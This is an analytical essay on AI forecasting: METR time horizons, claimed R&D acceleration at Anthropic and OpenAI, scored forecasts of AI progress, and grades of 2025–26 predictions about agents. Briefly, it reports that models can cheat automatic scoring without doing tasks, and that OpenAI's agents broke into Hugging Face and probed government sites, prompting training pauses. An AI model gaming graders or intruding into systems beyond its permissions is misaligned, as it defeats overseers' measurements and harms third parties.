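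The ratio matters for dates because forecasters often quote the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 1.6 doublings, or six and a half months, at a ratio of 0.32, and by 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months, at a ratio of 0.09. Many jobs also need a success rate above 80%. On METR's curve, with $\beta$ set to match the two published values, Opus 4.5 would reach 90% success only on tasks of about seven minutes, 95% on tasks of two minutes and 99% on tasks of seven seconds. The 99% figure is very unreliable, since a few faulty tasks could distort it. But the calculation supports Marcus's response to the excitement over Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% success and more at 95%.

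OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show the same gap. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

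That is a rough calculation, because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks in the data. Naam's adjusted figure was also 16 minutes. If the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents learned to finish many more long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The trend would then look nearly on schedule at the 50% horizon but almost stalled at the 80% horizon. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which would affect both figures.

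METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, few tasks limit the agent's resources, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results indicate almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a constant gap between tidy and untidy work would only make the forecast dates later. The trend would mislead forecasters only if the gap kept growing, as Naam claims it does.

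With automatic scoring, a model can also sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR changed or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to cheat on. Any successful cheating that METR misses makes a model's measured horizon too long. More capable models are probably better at cheating, in which case the error would grow over time and make the trend look steeper than it is.

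### Is AI bending the trend?

Every date in the table is based on a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, agents would handle month-long tasks in November 2027 rather than April 2028. If each took 10% longer than the one before, the date would be October 2028.

The best evidence about such a bend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an in-house version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical noise. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the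 benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

The 1.4 figure deserves more attention. It fits Naam's point that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively estimates, using the 1.4 figure reduces AI's contribution from a factor of 1.72 to 1.32. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed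 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that in informal polls, users of the best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely if that means AI is as valuable as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

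Still, a sincere answer of 12 is compatible with a company that has only doubled its pace. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the overall gain is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $s = 12$ and $f = 0.55$, the whole company moves about twice as fast. If AI were infinitely fast at that 55%, the company would still move only 2.2 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the other 45%, such as choosing what to study or waiting for experiments to finish.

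The companies' other measures need the same correction. Anthropic calculated that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% early in 2027, and two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that puts Claude near full automation by the end of 2027.

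OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% of the team or 30% of its computing power. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which requires that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI. The question was hypothetical, but 40% of the team is still far below that threshold.

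The gains were also very uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for serving models to users. When OpenAI asked who had supplied the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model, the researchers on the first stage of training credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Infobae reports, some researchers said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

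OpenAI's overall progress suggests a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. On its internal version of the ECI, OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months for OpenAI and every 4.3 months for the field. OpenAI's faster rate would bring month-long tasks about four months earlier.

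A METR test gives the doubters more support. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared what people and agents spend to achieve the same improvement. People need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. No model was cheaper than a person on budgets above $3,300.

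By contrast, an internal Anthropic test has models speed up training code, and Tom's Hardware reports that the best result went from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Code that can run 52 times faster had a lot of room for improvement, whereas volunteers had already spent nearly two years speeding up NanoGPT. Agents seem to be much better at finding easy gains than hard ones. AI companies have presumably made most of the easy improvements to their main training code, so the NanoGPT result is probably closer to the work that decides how fast frontier models improve. However, the NanoGPT result comes from models since replaced by newer ones, and METR could repeat the test cheaply.

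### What could slow the trend?

Agents would fail to reach month-long tasks before the end of 2030 only if the doubling time averaged more than 9.7 months from May 2026 onwards. That is longer than the doubling time in any of METR's trends, so progress would have to slow.

Computing power may limit how long a trend can continue. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Another year of growth at 62% a month would take the median to nearly $800,000 a day. No company could afford that, even at the lower prices OpenAI pays, so the use of agents in research has to grow more slowly than it did this autumn.

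The chips for training could also run short. Suppose, for illustration, that half of current progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power then grew half as fast, the doubling time would rise from four months to 5.3, and the projected date for month-long tasks would slip from April to November 2028. METR's researchers saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but they changed their minds several times during the study and said they were not confident.

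Companies can also pause training on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, less than two months after the second pause.

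A complete halt delays a forecast date by the length of the halt, so a two-week halt hardly matters. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every seven months instead of every four, they would reach month-long tasks 17 months later. The pauses of 2026 were also partial. Anthropic finished training runs for two unreleased models between August and October, and METR measured the doubled pace over the same period.

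These pauses matter more as evidence that a longer halt could follow. Each came after agents did something dangerous, and more capable agents could cause worse incidents, so a long halt probably becomes more likely as agents improve. Forecasts that assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" leave this out, and nobody has said how long a pause would have to last to count as substantial. A pause can also hide progress from outsiders, because public measurements level off if a company stops releasing models but keeps training them.

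Regulation could impose a longer halt, but the politics of late 2026 make one hard to predict. The Indian Express reported that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and that Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If the others take that position too, a long pause requires either an agreement they can verify or a government order. Forecasters can't estimate the chance of either from a doubling time.

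### From capability to use

Adoption is growing much more slowly. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%. Time horizons would double 14 times in that period if they doubled every four months. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, so a straight line may be too pessimistic, but the Census question also counts firms that use only a chatbot and no agents.

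Large companies are adopting agents faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents could still be useful, since a company may need more than a year to turn a working agent into profit. Forecasters who expected profits to follow capability within a year were wrong, however.

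Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to want it. Anthropic's experience is similar, with eight times the code but at most about twice the progress.

The need to check their work is probably the largest obstacle for agents. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at a task that takes a person an hour, and the person redoes every failure. If checking the result takes ten minutes, the person spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes per task, a saving of nearly two-thirds. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 52 minutes, and the agent saves only eight. Running a program often shows quickly whether it works, but checking a legal opinion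 may take almost as long as writing it. A longer time horizon doesn't shorten the check. After METR's result for Mythos Preview, the economics newsletter fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

Inside OpenAI, where the people who build the agents also use them, agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October 2026. The delay between capability and use can therefore range from a few months to decades, depending on the user. Allowing three years for adoption by ordinary companies would move a forecast from April 2028 to April 2031, but the three-year figure is based on far less data than the doubling time.

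## How accurate have scored forecasts of AI progress been?

Most panels whose forecasts have come due since 2022 underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Their forecasts about AI in everyday use erred in both directions, and far fewer of those have been scored. The longest scored panel forecast covered about six and a half years, so the record is more useful for judging predictions for 2030 than for judging LEAP's 2050 date for AGI.

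### Old dates for human-level AI

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass his conversation test 30% of the time. In 2011 another forecaster, Hall, expected AI to be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. Both were too early, but neither gave a probability that anyone could score. (Turing's 30% was the pass rate he expected, which is different from how sure he was.)

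Armstrong and Sotala (2012) cite both in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Other researchers had collected the predictions from literature dating back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if it gave a range and the median if it came from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date without adjustment.

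The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by half a century, so most must be wrong by many years, whenever it arrives. Just over a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study's best-known claim was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, with 34% of one group and 39% of the other in that range.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this claim to a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert. Resting on expert authority often meant that an expert had offered a hunch without an argument. An expert who presented a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

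Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by field. Among researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 54% of the predicted dates were 10 to 25 years away and 8% were more than 75 years away. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. This difference doesn't show whose dates were more accurate, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. That comparison is weak too, because the failed group could include only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, not those for later dates such as 2050.

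### The right number of milestones, in the wrong order

Smaller milestones make better tests because many resolve within a few years. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. For each task, the researchers estimated the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it.

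Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then and judged that ten had happened, though he thought the true count could be from seven to 15. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

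That is a good result on the overall pace, but the researchers' opinions about which tasks would come first hardly improved their score. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine milestones, would have scored 0.22. The researchers did know something about the order, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates at random, but their mistakes hurt their score about as much as that knowledge helped it. They underestimated AI in text and code and overestimated it in games and robotics.

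Levermore worried that his method was unfair to the forecasters because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten, he counted it as 10% after five and a half. Drawing a straight line between the stated years avoids this rounding but leaves the score at about 0.22, because it also raises the probabilities for tasks that AI still couldn't do.

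Other low scores need the same check. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a Metaculus AI forecasting tournament that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. The community's average score was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is much worse, but if only one in six of those questions resolved yes, always saying 17% would have scored 0.139, which is slightly better.

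The 2016 survey's record looks less impressive given how its successor did. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey again in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023, he found that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. He counted writing a good high-school history essay as a success, which Levermore hadn't. AI Impacts had put the same questions to a new group in the summer of 2022, and nine milestones came earlier than that group's median date while none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

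AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey. The panel expected an AI to beat poker champions in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, although the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. In both surveys, respondents put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away, and hard ones about 50. The typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between surveys. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because answers of five to ten years happened to be about right in 2016 but were far too long by 2022. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so the two groups may have differed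 in skill, but both were made up of researchers who had published at the same conferences.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, made forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

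The experts did better on AI, but still badly. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
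| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold level at the olympiad and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so their Brier scores are (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The scores are close even though the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely. If AI had failed to reach gold level, the experts' higher forecast would have added only 0.007 to their score, so on a question like this the Brier score penalizes being slightly too open-minded much less than being slightly too dismissive.

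All four results depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who missed that would probably have been wrong about all of them, so these aren't really four separate failures.

The results on climate technology help explain why the experts' lead on AI didn't carry over to the tournament as a whole. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which put them closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate. People may tend to expect a lot from the field they chose, in which case the AI experts' advantage came partly from working in a field that happened to speed up.

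Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the field to roughly the top sixth, and it is much larger than the difference between experts and superforecasters. A median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so it helps much less when everyone errs in the same direction. If the true score is 80 and three forecasters say 30, 50 and 70, their median is still 30 points too low.

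Even the medians did not beat simply extending the existing trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors that method, so this is only modest evidence that trends would also beat panels on AI. But it is one reason to take seriously the gap between LEAP's 2030 date for eight-hour tasks and METR's trend.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Forecasters do not always underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey that the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, opened around the end of 2024. Most of the 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

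| Measure for the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
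| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on benchmarks. The median forecasts were nearly exact for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so the respondents' confidence was about right.

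The FrontierMath forecast owed some of its accuracy to luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so their errors partly cancelled out. The SWE-bench Verified forecast predicted progress only slightly too early. By May 2026, the best score on SWE-Bench was 93.9%, according to Clark.

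Although AI improved quickly, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later. The difference was well within chance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, too, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Neither result supports choosing between AGI dates based on who predicts benchmarks best.

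### Forecasts that AI overtook early

LEAP's panel did worse than the AI Digest's readers, even though it had later information. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% at most a few weeks after the experts answered, and before the institute published their forecasts.

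That miss is somewhat less dramatic than it seems. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the section had only 15 problems. The experts were in effect predicting about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly have got the same result. The question also counts the best score by any model, so each new model adds another chance of a high score by luck. The experts' forecast was still too low, but five out of 15 is weak evidence of how far off it was.

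The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is probably also too low. In the same survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected three. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed, which was already above the public's forecast, and the experts' forecast allowed for only 18 more minutes of growth that year. If Naam's converted figure of nearly nine hours for the autumn's best models is about right, all three forecasts were far too low.

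Part of the error came from the starting figure of 1.5 hours, which was out of date before the survey ended. The same thing happened with revenue in the AI Digest survey, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion included an old number for OpenAI. When a quantity doubles every few months, a forecast that starts from a figure one doubling too old will be half the true value even if the growth rate is exactly right. Specialists have this problem too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts only a month or so old "already feel much too conservative".

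### Does the error extend to real work and to 2030?

People probably underestimate AI progress in general by less than their benchmark forecasts suggest. Researchers tend to build a benchmark for a skill that AI is just starting to acquire, and companies then work to raise the score. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model.

The 2016 survey included several tasks that people do for a living, and the forecasts for these were wrong in both directions. By Alexander's count, AI could transcribe speech as well as people four years before the median forecast, and it could write simple Python code five years early. But the researchers had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, provide telephone banking by 2022 and translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, and none of these had happened when he wrote in June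 2023. Laundry needs a robot and a bank can't tolerate many mistakes, but translation needs neither a robot nor access to anyone's money, so the forecasts were not too optimistic only for physical or high-risk tasks.

Revenue is the best evidence that panels can underestimate how much AI is used as well as how capable it is. The AI Digest's respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, yet their median forecast for revenue at the end of 2025 was only about half the actual figure. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold to $30.4 billion. However, revenue measures what customers pay for AI rather than how much work it does, and McKinsey's surveys found no rise in the share of companies that saw an effect on their profits. The AI Digest's respondents also expected public concern about technology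 to rise to 2%, more than three times the actual figure.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a different bias because its writers grade their own predictions. Each edition ends with several predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial successes count as half. The exact percentage doesn't mean much, given the self-grading and the fact that five of the ten predictions from 2025 were graded as partial successes. The predictions also don't include probabilities, so we can't tell whether the writers were overconfident.

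Many of the predictions that missed did come true, but late. In 2023, for example, the writers predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer. They tend to predict events too early because they choose dramatic ones and allow little time, whereas panels answering questions about benchmarks tend to expect progress too late. A forecaster's apparent optimism or pessimism therefore depends partly on who chose the questions. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, the writers scored 75% on products, adoption and company behaviour, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics. The first group had only ten predictions and the others had four each, so the scores are at most a hint that adoption is easier to predict than investment or geopolitics.

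For predictions about 2030, readers have good reason to move a panel's date earlier if the question concerns a benchmark with a clear trend. LEAP's date of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks is the obvious example, because the panel has been too low on similar questions and its own figures imply an earlier year. But a large correction would be risky. The AI Digest's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was already too high, so raising it on the assumption that panels always underrate AI would have made it less accurate.

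There is much less reason to adjust LEAP's forecast that AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, because none of these scored forecasts measured how much work AI assists. LEAP's AGI date is even harder to judge, because long-range medians have been unstable and impossible to score. On Metaculus, the median for the easier of two AGI questions began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose again and then dropped sharply in April 2022. The event has one true date, so at least some of those medians were many years off. Alexander warns that people use this kind of uncertainty selectively, with those who expect AGI late saying that forecasters fall for hype and those who expect it soon saying that forecasters are always caught off guard.

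The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will provide a direct test, because it asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the penalties will be 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters. If he doesn't, they will be 0.008 and 0.0001, which puts the superforecasters ahead by too little to matter.

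## How did the predictions about agents for 2025 and 2026 turn out?

Most of the famous predictions that agents would change work in 2025 did not come true on time. Those about writing software came true later, at least inside AI companies, but those about ordinary office work mostly haven't. Sceptics were more accurate about timing, though one well-known claim that agents didn't work was out of date within two months.

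A prediction gets the grade "met on time" if the event happened by the last date the speaker gave, "met late" if it happened after that but before December 2026, and "missed" if it still hasn't happened. It is "not checkable" if nothing could have contradicted it, or if nobody has published the figure that would settle it. A prediction with two plausible readings gets a grade for each.

The speaker's original words matter because later accounts can misstate a prediction. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had predicted AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months, but he had said three to six months.

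### Joining the workforce

Altman's *Reflections* (2025) says only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce, so the prediction can't be checked. Without the "may", the claim that agents would join the workforce held up fairly well. By September 2025, Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $500 million and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

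The second half did worse. A randomised trial by METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made open-source developers slower. Those tools were weaker than the agents that followed, so the trial is weak evidence about the end of the year. The clearest change in output came in 2026 at Anthropic, which builds agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in March agents there began working more hours than people. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the working hours include that waiting, six agent hours contain about 1.2 hours of activity.

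Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, was more specific than Altman. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reports that he expected ChatGPT to move beyond answering questions that year to tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and advertised it with an animation of the agent booking a trip. As a promise about a product, the prediction came true on schedule, though OpenAI could fulfil that part simply by releasing one.

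The prediction was wrong about what people would use ChatGPT for. The AI Futures Project found that such agents struggled to gain widespread use. Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is only one anecdote, but hotel booking sites also have many drop-down menus, so agents could have the same problem there.

In September 2024, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said he wanted "a billion agents with our customers" within 12 months (Ford and Chang, 2024, *Salesforce shares surge on news of CEO Benioff’s billion-agent AI strategy*). This was a goal rather than a forecast, and it is safe to say Salesforce missed it. The company reports deals, revenue and completed tasks, but not the number of agents. About six weeks after the deadline, its agent product, Agentforce,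 had 18,500 customers, only 9,500 of them paying, according to the news site Salesforce Ben. To reach a billion, those customers would have needed an average of about 54,000 agents each.

In February 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced that its agents had completed 2.4 billion tasks in total, an average of 2.4 per agent if there were a billion agents. Agentforce was bringing in $800 million a year, or about 2% of the company's revenue. By the end of October, Salesforce (2026) had counted 15.2 billion tasks, nearly half of them in the latest quarter, although that quarter's count also included agents from newly added products.

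### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

If Amodei meant 90% of everybody's code, he was wrong. In January 2026, Fortune put the AI-written share at 20% to 40% in most businesses outside Anthropic. The latest broad figure comes from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody can review before it becomes part of a program. The figure therefore counts proposals, not accepted lines of code,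 and people's own pull requests may also contain AI-written code. If the share follows an S-shaped curve through those two points, it will reach 90% in the autumn of 2027, two years after Amodei's deadline. Two points are very weak evidence for a curve, but he seems to have been right that the share would rise.

If he meant Anthropic's own code, the answer depends on who was counting:

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source of the figure |
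|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | An Anthropic spokesperson |
| May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% of "contributions" | Anthropic's filing for its share sale |

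The October estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), which drew partly on conversations with Anthropic's staff. That month, Amodei had said in an interview with Benioff that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all its code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Fortune (2026) reported both January figures, which came from Anthropic's own staff and differ by up to 30 percentage points.

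Anthropic therefore probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the prediction. Amodei's prediction came true, but eight to 12 months after the last date he gave. Redwood Research had expected it to take nine to 15 months, which was much closer but may still have been slightly early. The claim about "essentially all" code can't be checked because it only said this "may" happen. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei's main fault had been to make the matter sound too simple.

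People who quote him usually leave out what he said next, which was that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. That part has held up. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that people still direct the development of Anthropic's models. The company also grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, even as agents came to write most of its code.

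The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the programmer's work. The 900 lines may also be worth very little. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly grading of such claims, Taylor marked Amodei's prediction false, partly because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure.

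Anthropic's own figures are hard to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, and that each engineer added over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote the remaining 10%, each engineer would be writing up to 4.5 times as much by hand as before, which is hard to believe. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. That may be the true share, or the two figures may count different things, since the filing doesn't define a "contribution". The filing also warns that third parties haven't verified several of the company's operating figures. One quarter earlier, Anthropic had put the increase for a typical engineer at only eight times, and METR estimates that the company's overall progress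 is only about twice as fast as before.

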